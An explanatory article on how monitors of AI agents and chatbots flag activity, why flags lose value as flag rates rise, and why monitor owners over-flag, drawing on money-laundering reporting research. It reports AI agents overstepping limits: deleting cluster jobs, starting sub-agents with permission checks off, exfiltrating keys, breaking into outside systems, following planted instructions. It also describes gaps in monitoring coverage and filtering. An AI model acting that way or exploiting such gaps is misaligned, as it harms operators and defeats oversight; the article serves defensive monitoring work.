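# When AI monitors flag almost everything: false alarms, alert fatigue and selective enforcement

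## How AI monitoring works, from flag to sanction

In AI monitoring, software called a monitor checks activity on a computer system for rule violations. The activity may be the work of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software), a person's conversation with a chatbot, or a post on a social network. The monitor can be a list of fixed rules, a classifier that recognises one type of content, or a language model with written instructions. It marks some cases as suspicious, and each mark is called a flag. People or other software must then decide whether anyone broke a rule and what should follow.

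Flagging works as long as it picks out a small and unusually suspicious share of cases. If a monitor flags nearly every case, who faces a sanction is determined later, perhaps by a second filter, the order of a queue, or the judgment of whoever happens to open the case.

### Three kinds of monitor

Agent monitors read trajectories, the full records of agents' runs: their instructions, any visible reasoning, their tool calls (requests to act outside their own text, such as deleting a file) and the results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an ordinary example. A coding agent at the company, which develops the Claude models, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked the step and prompted the user for instructions.

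Misuse classifiers scan conversations between people and chatbots. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one type of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If a user seems to want a batch of spam emails, a classifier can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's reply. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the reply.

A content filter can flag a post because it contains a word with a long history as a racial slur. Meta's *How review teams work* uses this example to explain why Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, still needs human reviewers. Some people use the word as abuse and others as a form of self-empowerment, and the word alone doesn't show which use is meant.

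### From activity to sanction

A monitor can flag only the activity it reads, and a good deal of activity is not monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. Anthropic has partly done so in its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, which gives sampling rates for separate streams of internal traffic, from full coverage of the reasoning in its most common agent set-ups down to 0.02% of traffic at large. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later company document, recounts a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, outside both logging and monitoring. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and staff found out because one of these deleted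 a large number of jobs.

A monitor often starts by producing a score. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers a free moderation model. According to its guide, the model reads a text or an image and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as harassment or violence, representing its confidence that the content belongs in that category. Content that scores above a chosen threshold is flagged. Developers can base their own policies on the scores, though OpenAI warns that these policies may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless material. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a wasted review, which an operator can't determine from the scores alone.

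In many pipelines, a second automated stage checks flags before a human reads them. In such a cascade, a sensitive monitor that uses little compute passes its flags to a more thorough one. In Anthropic's April figures, the monitor that reads both the prompts and the agent's output flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it covered, and a second stage dismissed 95% of those flags, leaving roughly five items in every 10,000. Software then summarises what remains and sends the most worrying actions to the company's researchers, who read on the order of 50 trajectories a week across the whole pipeline.

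A cascade can also start with a very broad first stage. After Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. A first-stage flag was very weak evidence of a break-in, but that was acceptable because Claude could review every flagged transcript in the second stage.

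However, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. Anthropic's April update contains two examples. Mythos Preview twice mass-deleted cluster jobs by accident, and the first-stage monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic says this was probably because the second stage concentrates on high-risk pathways.

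Flags that survive the filters wait in a queue for human review. Review capacity, the number of flags that people can examine properly in a given time, is small compared with the volume of activity. Meta's *How technology detects violations* describes billions of posts a day and thousands of reviewers. Most of Meta's removals are therefore automatic, and reviewers get mainly the unclear cases. Meta ranks these cases by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Only the last factor concerns whether the post is a violation. This ranking is a sensible way to prevent harm, but it also means that two posts with the same wording can have quite different chances of being reviewed.

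Reviewers supply what the monitor lacked, mostly context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged conversation together with the surrounding exchange and the user's behaviour over time. When Microsoft monitors for abuse of the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service, software does this second reading by default. People may step in when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

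A reviewer can find a violation, escalate the case to someone more senior or specialised, or dismiss the flag. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff wrongly dismissed as false alarms some flags on training environments, the practice tasks used to train the company's models. As a result, the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

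According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company may warn users, limit sharing, or restrict or terminate accounts, after weighing legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. Users can appeal. On ChatGPT, OpenAI typically responds to a flag by warning the user or blocking the reply, and bans accounts only in a very limited set of circumstances. Microsoft emails the customer and usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending access, except in severe or recurring cases.

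When an agent misbehaves, there is no account holder to punish in the same sense. Anthropic's staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal chat and weigh how much effort an investigation deserves. They may then reverse the damage, look for similar actions, add a security patch or change how the company trains its models. They are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to serious harm, so people still decide which confirmed problems to act on.

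### Blocking before, reviewing after

Monitors can act before or after harm occurs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each tool call before it runs. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks a call, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to asking for manual approval. Anthropic built a stricter version for its test environments in August 2026. When that classifier detects an attempt to escape the environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

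Offline monitoring, by contrast, examines records of actions after they are over. It cannot stop those actions, so it is acceptable mainly where someone can still undo the damage. But it can reveal suspicious patterns across many conversations, even when a single message may look innocent. Anthropic uses such patterns when it decides on warnings or account closures.

If a blocking monitor stopped nearly every action, work would halt and users would soon complain. An offline monitor can flag nearly everything without users noticing, because the flags go into a queue for later review. Most problems with excessive flagging therefore arise in that later review, or in hybrid systems that pause until a person clicks "approve".

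### The basic rates

Several rates help describe how well a monitor separates violations from harmless cases, meaning simply cases that break no rule. The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations, and the flag rate is the share that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and each of these flags is a false alarm. Lift is precision divided by the base rate. A lift of 1 means that a flagged case is no more likely to be a violation than a randomly chosen case.

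The table applies these rates to three invented situations with 1,000 cases each.

| | Selective monitor | Weak monitor | Perfect monitor, broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 20 | 20 | 950 |
| Violations flagged | 16 | 19 | 950 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 64 | 931 | 0 |
| Base rate | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| Flag rate | 8% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 20% | 2% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 95% | 100% |
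| False positive rate | 6.5% | 95% | 0% |
| Lift | 10 | 1 | 1.05 |

The selective monitor is wrong four times out of five when it raises a flag, which sounds bad, and yet its flags are very useful: they make a case ten times as likely to be a violation. The weak monitor has the better recall. It gets there by flagging almost everyone. Recall quoted without a flag rate is therefore close to worthless, since a monitor that flags every case has perfect recall by construction. (Precision follows from the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate by a short formula, which the next section derives.)

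In practice nobody knows all of these numbers. Flag rates are easy to count, but measuring precision requires people to check a fair sample of flags. Recall is harder still to measure because no one has a list of the violations that the monitor missed, so companies plant some. GovAI describes how OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of harmful actions that a misbehaving agent might take, and count how many the monitor flags. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI observes that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The recall of the whole pipeline can also be lower than the monitor's, because a flagged attack may never reach a reviewer or the reviewer may not escalate it. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer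 and the share that the reviewer then escalates.

### Weak monitors and broad rules

Suppose reviewers have time to examine 50 flags and pick them at random. If they draw from the selective monitor's 80 flags, they can expect to find ten violations. If they draw from the weak monitor's 950, they can expect to find one, the same as if they had picked 50 cases at random without the monitor. Under the broad rule, all 50 flags are violations, and another 900 people who broke the same rule hear nothing about it.

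Most of the weak monitor's flags are mistakes. For example, according to OpenAI's moderation guide, a monitor can flag a model's refusal to help with something dangerous because the refusal mentions the dangerous thing. Better engineering can reduce such errors. For instance, a second stage might check whether the reply contains any instructions.

When a rule is broad, the flags are correct. The same guide shows a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. The score is right because OpenAI defines the category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and war films do. An operator who banned everything in that category would ban the war film, and a more accurate classifier would only flag it with more confidence. Claude Code's original permission system is an even clearer example, because software can apply its rule almost without error. According to Anthropic's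 *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the system by default asked the user to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Those actions are most of what a coding agent does, so the requests hardly distinguished dangerous steps from routine ones, and users approved 97% of the requests.

Even a perfect monitor does not fix a rule that is too broad. Someone must narrow the rule or say openly which violations will have consequences. Until then, whoever chooses which violators to sanction decides the rule that people actually live under. Legal scholars know this problem from laws that nearly everyone breaks.

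A weak monitor and an overly broad rule can both produce a long queue and many dismissals. Records of dismissals may not show which is the problem. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, can dismiss or deprioritise a flagged case because it violates nothing or because it is low risk, and a low-risk case may still have broken a rule. An operator could distinguish the two problems by drawing a random sample of flags and asking reviewers whether each case broke the rule as written and whether it deserved a response. Many cases that did not break the rule would point to a weak monitor. If most cases broke the rule but did not deserve a response, the rule is too broad, and money spent on a better classifier will not shorten the queue.

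## Why flags lose information as the flag rate rises

How informative a flag is depends on the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate. For example, the selective monitor in the table above flags 16 of 20 violations and 64 of 980 harmless cases, so 20% of its 80 flags are correct.

The calculation works the same way for any monitor. Correct flags, as a share of all cases, equal the base rate times the recall. False alarms equal the share of harmless cases times the false positive rate. Together they make up the flag rate:

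flag rate = (base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Precision is the part of the flag rate that consists of correct flags:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ flag rate

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a violation (the recall) into the probability of a violation given a flag (the precision). Lift is precision divided by the base rate, so the base rate cancels out:

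lift = recall ÷ flag rate

Recall cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the flag rate. A monitor that flags a tenth of all cases can make a flagged case at most ten times as likely to be a violation as a random one. The limit falls to 2 if the monitor flags half of all cases and to 1.05 if it flags 95%, however sophisticated it is. If it flags everything, lift is 1 and precision equals the base rate.

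A monitor that flags nearly everything can still be informative about the few cases it doesn't flag. If it flags 950 of 1,000 runs and misses no violation, reviewers can safely skip the other 50. But they still have 950 runs to check, and the flags don't help them decide which to check first.

### Precision close to the base rate

It is easy to mistake a flag rate equal to the base rate for a sign that a monitor is useless. In fact a perfect monitor always has that flag rate, because it flags every violation and nothing else. If 81 of 1,000 runs break a rule, a perfect monitor flags 81 runs. A program that flags 81 runs at random has the same flag rate, but it finds only six or seven of the violations. Precision separates the two: it is 100% for the perfect monitor and about 8.1%, the base rate, for the random one. The warning sign is therefore precision close to the base rate. (A perfect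 monitor of a rule that nearly everyone breaks shows it too, since precision cannot rise above 100%.)

For the same reason, high precision can't be interpreted without knowing the base rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests detectors of failed agent runs and finds precision between 97% and 99%. But 144 of the 165 test runs were failures, so a random pick would have been right 87% of the time, and the lift (precision divided by the base rate) is only about 1.1. One of the detectors finds 63% of failures at a false positive rate of 10%. If only 5% of runs failed, its precision would be 25%, a lift of 5. If 1% failed, its precision would be 6%, a lift of 6. A flag from the same detector gives a reviewer more information when failures are uncommon, even though it is more often wrong.

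### Rare violations

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for attackers. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Healthy people are so much more common that their false positives far outnumber the true positives.

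Axelsson then imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and 100,000 logged events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, a rate that would still look excellent in most evaluations, it produces 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

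The false positive rate matters so much because almost every case is harmless. For at least half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate can be no higher than roughly the base rate times the recall. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He compared published detectors with the target false positive rate of one in 100,000. The best came close, but several had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Axelsson acknowledged that the traffic figures were assumptions, but the argument depends only on intrusions being rare.

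When harmful events are rare, even a worthless detector is almost always correct when it raises no alarm. In Axelsson's example, 99.998% of events are harmless. An operator therefore cannot infer much about how good a detector is from months in which it correctly raised no alarm.

### Two monitors on the same agent runs

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) provides enough data to apply the formulas to two monitors of coding agents. Its benchmark contains 9,429 trajectories, all written by language models because companies do not release their logs and genuine incidents are too rare for statistical analysis. The researchers first collected 127 incident patterns from agents they had observed, security databases and reports of AI failures. One of the observed agents copied secret access keys to an outside address while moving data.

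For each pattern, GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote pairs of runs on the same task. In the clean run the agent does its job faithfully, and in the rogue run it breaks a rule at a chosen step. Another model then checked the labels, and team members with security experience reviewed the disputed ones. The main test set has 7,935 runs, of which 639, or 8.1%, are rogue. Felicia and colleagues chose that share as realistic for deployed agents, but did not measure it in a company's traffic. Another 1,278 runs are for training. The last 216, half of them rogue, come from incident templates the researchers had not used while developing the monitors.

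The first monitor is a guardrail of 847 fixed text patterns that the researchers derived from standard security rule sets. The second is a language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which reads each step in context with written safety instructions. On the 216 fresh trajectories, the pattern rules flagged 93 of the 108 rogue runs, but also 84 of the 108 clean ones. The judge flagged 103 rogue runs and six clean ones. The table applies these rates to the benchmark's base rate of 8.1% and to a base rate of 0.1%.

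| | Pattern rules | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.1% | 95.4% |
| False positive rate | 77.8% | 5.6% |
| **Base rate 8.1%** | | |
| Flag rate | 78% | 13% |
| Precision | 8.9% | 60% |
| Lift | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| **Base rate 0.1%** | | |
| Flag rate | 78% | 5.7% |
| Precision | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| Lift | 1.1 | 17 |

At the benchmark's base rate, a flag from the pattern rules raises the probability that a run is rogue from 8.1% to 8.9%, while a flag from the judge raises it to 60%. Recall alone doesn't show this difference, because the two monitors have fairly similar recall.

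At a base rate of 0.1%, even the judge's flags are mostly wrong. Among 100,000 runs, it finds about 95 of the 100 rogue ones and raises some 5,600 false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be almost sixty times lower. A base rate of 0.1% is not an extreme assumption. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity over tens of millions of coding runs, which is at most one run in 10,000, and many of these alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor may have missed violations, so this flag rate does not establish the base rate, but it suggests that serious misbehaviour can be far rarer than 8.1%.

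The judge's 1.7% and the rules' 8.9% are both low, but they need different remedies. A run flagged by the judge is still 17 times as likely to be rogue as the average run. Reviewers could find nearly all of the rogue runs by reading 5,700 trajectories instead of 100,000, and a more careful second monitor could shorten the list further. With the pattern rules, they would have to read about 78,000 trajectories to find 86 rogue runs, which is hardly better than reading at random.

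The judge's figures are uncertain. It raised six false alarms in 108 harmless runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 12% for its false alarm rate. Its precision at the benchmark's base rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 40% to 75%. The choice of harmless runs matters even more. When Felicia and colleagues tested both monitors on the 1,278 paired trajectories, the judge flagged 36.4% of clean runs and the rules 18.6%, reversing their order on the fresh set. The judge's recall on the paired trajectories was 62%, which would give it a precision of only about 13% at a base rate of 8.1%. The researchers trust the fresh set more because they had developed the rules on the same templates as the paired trajectories. That is a good reason to prefer the fresh set for comparing the two monitors, but an operator's own harmless traffic may resemble neither set.

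### Why recall, accuracy and AUROC can look good

A monitor can always gain recall by flagging more cases, so the rules' 86% recall shows very little on its own. Accuracy, the share of all cases a monitor classifies correctly, can instead favor a monitor that flags too little. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a program that always gives the more common answer can be highly accurate when the other answer is rare. If one run in 1,000 is rogue, a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. The judge is right about 94% of the time, although it finds nearly all the rogue runs and the program finds none.

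Many evaluations report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The score depends on what share of the test cases are violations. If half are, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.667. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell from an agent's early steps that its plan will end in something unethical, using equal numbers of ethical and unethical plans. The smallest model in the comparison scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same score that flagging everything would give and higher than GPT-4o's average of 0.613.

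*PreAct-Bench* also recalculates precision for a base rate of 8%, its estimate of the share of chatbot queries that are malicious. In its example, a detector correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones. Among 100 queries, eight of them malicious, it flags about seven malicious and nine harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct. The open model Gemma 3 27B had a respectable F1 of 0.839 on the balanced test, but its precision would be 35% at the 8% base rate.

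AUROC, the most common summary of how well a monitor ranks cases, is the area under the monitor's ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Every curve ends at the point where the monitor flags everything, and both rates are 100% because it catches every violation but also flags every harmless case. A monitor that flags at random lies on the diagonal of the plot, where recall equals the false positive rate and lift is 1.

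AUROC compares one violation with one harmless case at a time, so it stays the same whether harmless cases outnumber violations two to one or a thousand to one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools for predicting violent crime, estimates that a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% if half the people assessed go on to commit violence, about 25% if a tenth do, and about 10% if 3% do.

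The same thing happens with monitors of AI agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors of agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker, for instance in a web page that the agent reads. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every correct one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%. Another detector's precision would be three times as high at the 2% attack rate, although its AUROC was only modestly higher, at 0.936.

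Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Where test sets mixed attacks with harmless runs, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Knowing the base rate would still not be enough to predict precision, because some harmless runs are much easier to mistake for attacks than others. If attacks made up 2% of runs, the first detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all the kind easily mistaken for attacks.

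Another weakness of AUROC is that it covers every threshold, including ones few operators would choose, such as those that flag half of all harmless cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a monitor meant to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. This can happen when a few harmless cases get the highest scores, because a strict threshold must then lie above them and misses the violations that score lower. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and considers the test too small to settle how good the monitor is, but the example shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold.

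### How small error rates add up over a run

A monitor that checks every step of a long run has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the probability of a false alarm at each step is p and the steps are independent of one another. A run of n harmless steps then gets through without any flag with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

share of harmless runs with at least one flag = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per step, Gao calculates, this share is 23% for runs of five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

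Real flags cluster in the same runs, so fewer runs are flagged than if flags were independent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) set a monitor to flag 5% of an agent's harmless calls to its language model. The monitor scored a median of 23 calls per harmless run. If flags had been independent, about 69% of these runs would have had at least one, but 59% did.

When false alarms cluster in a few runs, fewer runs are flagged, but an operator can't tell how many from the rate per step alone. At a 5% rate per step, the share of runs with a flag could be as low as 5%, if all the false alarms fell on the same few runs, or as high as 100%, if they were spread as widely as possible across runs of 20 steps or more. The operator therefore has to count flagged runs directly. Gao shows that confirming, with 95% confidence, that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5% of runs requires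 at least 59 independent harmless runs. Many calls from a single run still count as one run.

False alarms on individual calls add up over a run, which makes a flag on the whole run weaker evidence of a violation. If a monitor flags 59% of harmless runs and violations are rare, a flagged run is at most about 1.7 times as likely to contain a violation as a run picked at random (a lift of 1.7), even if the monitor flags every bad run. Keeping false alarms to 5% of runs with 23 independent calls would require a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per call.

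The same arithmetic helps explain why the pattern rules in *StepShield* flag so many clean runs. With an average of about 13 steps per run, a false alarm rate of 11% per step would flag 78% of clean runs if steps were independent. Under the same assumption, the judge's false alarm rate of 5.6% per run corresponds to less than 0.5% per step. Many of the individual rules may therefore be fairly selective, even though the 847 rules together flag most of the runs they check.

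Accumulation can also inflate recall. A rogue run usually begins with harmless steps, and if the monitor raises a false alarm on one of them, the run counts as detected. Most of the rules' high recall came from such false alarms. Felicia and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the rules' alerts on rogue runs came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% of the rogue runs that the rules detected got their first flag at the violation or within the next three steps, compared with 89% for the judge. Picking a step at random would have achieved 24%.

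If a flag sends a single step to a reviewer, the reviewer's workload grows with the flag rate per step. If a flag stops the whole run, the false-alarm rate per run determines how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. Flags can also accumulate across a person's conversations. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a chatbot user who has 200 of them has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. For someone with ten such conversations, the chance is just under 10%, so an operator that investigates every flagged account will mostly be investigating its heaviest users.

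## Why monitors come to flag too much

An operator can cut false alarms by raising the threshold at which a monitor flags a case. Many don't, often because the people who set the threshold suffer more from a missed violation than from a needless review. The best evidence comes from banking, where governments have for decades fined banks that fail to report suspicious customers.

### The cost-based threshold

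Suppose that a case has probability p of being a violation. Let C_miss be the cost of missing a violation and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, which includes the reviewer's time, the interrupted work and any harm to a wrongly suspected person. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss, while flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

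If the two costs are equal, the operator should flag cases that are more likely than not to be violations. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 5%, and at 99 times as much it drops to 1%. So a low threshold can be perfectly sensible, for instance in a monitor that looks for agents about to destroy data. (The threshold applies to the least suspicious case that the monitor flags. Precision across all flags will usually be higher.)

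Monitors start to flag too much when their owners are blamed for misses but don't bear the full burden of false alarms. Imagine a company that loses 19 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. Its safety team owns the monitor and takes the blame for misses, but another department reviews the flags. If the team feels only a tenth of the loss from a false alarm, its best threshold is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 19), or about 0.5%, when the best threshold for the whole company is 5%. If the team feels none of that loss, its best threshold is zero, and it flags everything. Doubling the blame for misses also roughly halves a low threshold. Legal duties to report child abuse material put this kind of pressure on large platforms, and OpenAI has lowered its own threshold for referring users to the police.

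The formula also treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, which is only realistic while reviewers have time to spare. Once they are at capacity, each extra flag displaces another, which may have marked a real violation. A team that adds a thousand weak flags to a shared queue makes everyone else's flags less likely to be read properly, but this harm doesn't show up in the team's own results.

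### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyzes how such incentives affect the reports that banks send to governments. In the United States, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction involves a crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, which makes it available to investigators. Banks also report every cash transaction above $10,000, but criminals can evade that rule by splitting up their deposits. When the government introduced suspicious activity reports in 1996, it left "suspicious" vague so that criminals would not know what to avoid.

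The government fines banks for failing to report, but not for reporting innocent customers. One bank reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. Takáts's model has the same one-sided penalty and runs in five steps:

1. A customer makes a transfer, which is either legal or money laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or low signal of how suspicious the transfer is, and the signal is sometimes wrong.
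3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal behind it. It decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

A bank that has seen the signal will file a report if that costs less than the fine it can expect for staying silent. In other words, it reports when

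probability of laundering > cost of a report ÷ (chance of discovery × fine)

This is a cost-based threshold again, but it contains only the bank's costs. The government's wasted investigations are missing from it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a higher fine can lead a bank to report every transfer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 45 laundering transfers and 95 legal ones, so a high-signal transfer has a 32% chance of being laundering. Five of the 860 low-signal transfers, or 0.6%, are also laundering. Each report costs the bank $100, and the government discovers 1% of unreported laundering. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting a low-signal transfer has an expected cost of $58, so the bank reports only the 140 high-signal transfers. If the fine rises to $2 million, the expected cost rises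 to $116, and the bank reports all 1,000. Precision falls from 32% to the base rate of 5%, and a report no longer helps the government identify which transfers are laundering.

Takáts found that fines can also be too low for the bank to bother monitoring. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase, because banks start to send useful reports, and later fall back to where they began. Takáts called this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which higher tax rates eventually bring in less revenue. Society is worse off with excessive fines than with none, because the bank still spends money on monitoring and useless reports.

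There may be no good level of fines. If a report costs a bank far less than monitoring, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. FinCEN estimated that a report took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, and Takáts warned that technology would probably reduce the cost of reporting. AI monitors can produce another flag at almost no cost.

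The result depends on the government seeing only whether a bank reported a transfer. If banks could also pass on how suspicious each transfer looked, investigators could start with the most suspicious ones, even if banks reported everything. Many AI monitors produce a suspicion score, so an operator can avoid some of the damage by showing reviewers the score as well as the flag.

Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks pay for the investigators' attention they use, and the government could return the money to the banking industry without weakening the incentive. Another option was a "safe harbour", a period during which banks with a good reporting record would face no fines. The model also implies that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more. Unreported laundering would come to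 light more often, so the same fine would put more pressure on banks to report.

### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts's evidence came from the United States. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were fairly steady. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks increasingly believed they should file more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

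These trends fit the model, but they cover less than a decade in one country, and the attacks of September 2001 changed much else about law enforcement. Prosecutions may have fallen because prosecutors turned to other crimes. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence that banks were filing to protect themselves, though it doesn't show that the extra filings caused the fall in prosecutions.

Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, compared the United States and the Netherlands after both had replaced precise reporting rules with a vaguer duty to report what looked suspicious. American reports multiplied, but Dutch reports halved, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Annual Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch financial intelligence unit, which screens the reports, judged 48% of those from banks to be suspicious.

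The halving depends on leaving out businesses that send money abroad for customers. These businesses filed 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007, and including them, the total rose that year to 214,040. Unger and van Waarden excluded them because two large firms had just come under the reporting duty and because most of their transfers were small. Excluding them was reasonable, but the Dutch authorities also raised one of the reporting thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000 in 2005, which would have reduced reports anyway. The evidence on quality is also indirect. The 48% figure covers a single year, and convictions may have risen partly because money laundering became a separate offence in Dutch law only in 2001.

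The Dutch figures are consistent with Takáts's argument. The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for €11,250 or less, while American banks had paid fines of $24 million to $80 million. Unger and van Waarden observe that low fines, few reports and many convictions are what one would expect from Takáts's remedy. They disagree with him about whether the United States could adopt it, because heavy penalties and frequent lawsuits are found throughout its legal system. They also credit the Dutch unit's access to police, tax and social security records, which helped it sort the reports it received but somewhat reduced privacy.

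A study of Italian banks is a more direct challenge. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used quarterly data on 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. It compared how reporting changed at the 325 banks that inspectors visited and at similar banks without an inspection. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%. Low-risk and high-risk reports increased by similar amounts, according to the financial intelligence unit's ratings, and the share of high-risk reports didn't change significantly. If fear of punishment had only produced defensive filing, the additional reports should have been mostly low-risk.

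Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a financial penalty. Pressure from the authorities therefore made banks report more, as Takáts assumed, but the extra reports were about as good as the old ones. The banks' own ratings also improved, as they filed 17% more reports that they labelled high-risk and only 7% more that they labelled low-risk. Gara and colleagues acknowledge that banks may have become better at finding laundering or merely wanted to look as if they had.

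The researchers worked for the central bank and the intelligence unit, which carried out the inspections. These authorities also didn't choose banks at random, and a high risk rating doesn't mean that anyone was convicted. But the study measures the quality of reports much more directly than Takáts's national trends do. It rules out the simple view that pressure to report always lowers quality, but not the Laffer curve, because Italian penalties may have been on the rising part, where more pressure still produces useful reports. That flexibility is a weakness of the theory, because almost any result fits unless someone can say in advance where a country lies on the curve.

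### Suspicious activity reports today

American filings have kept growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. FinCEN also imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025.

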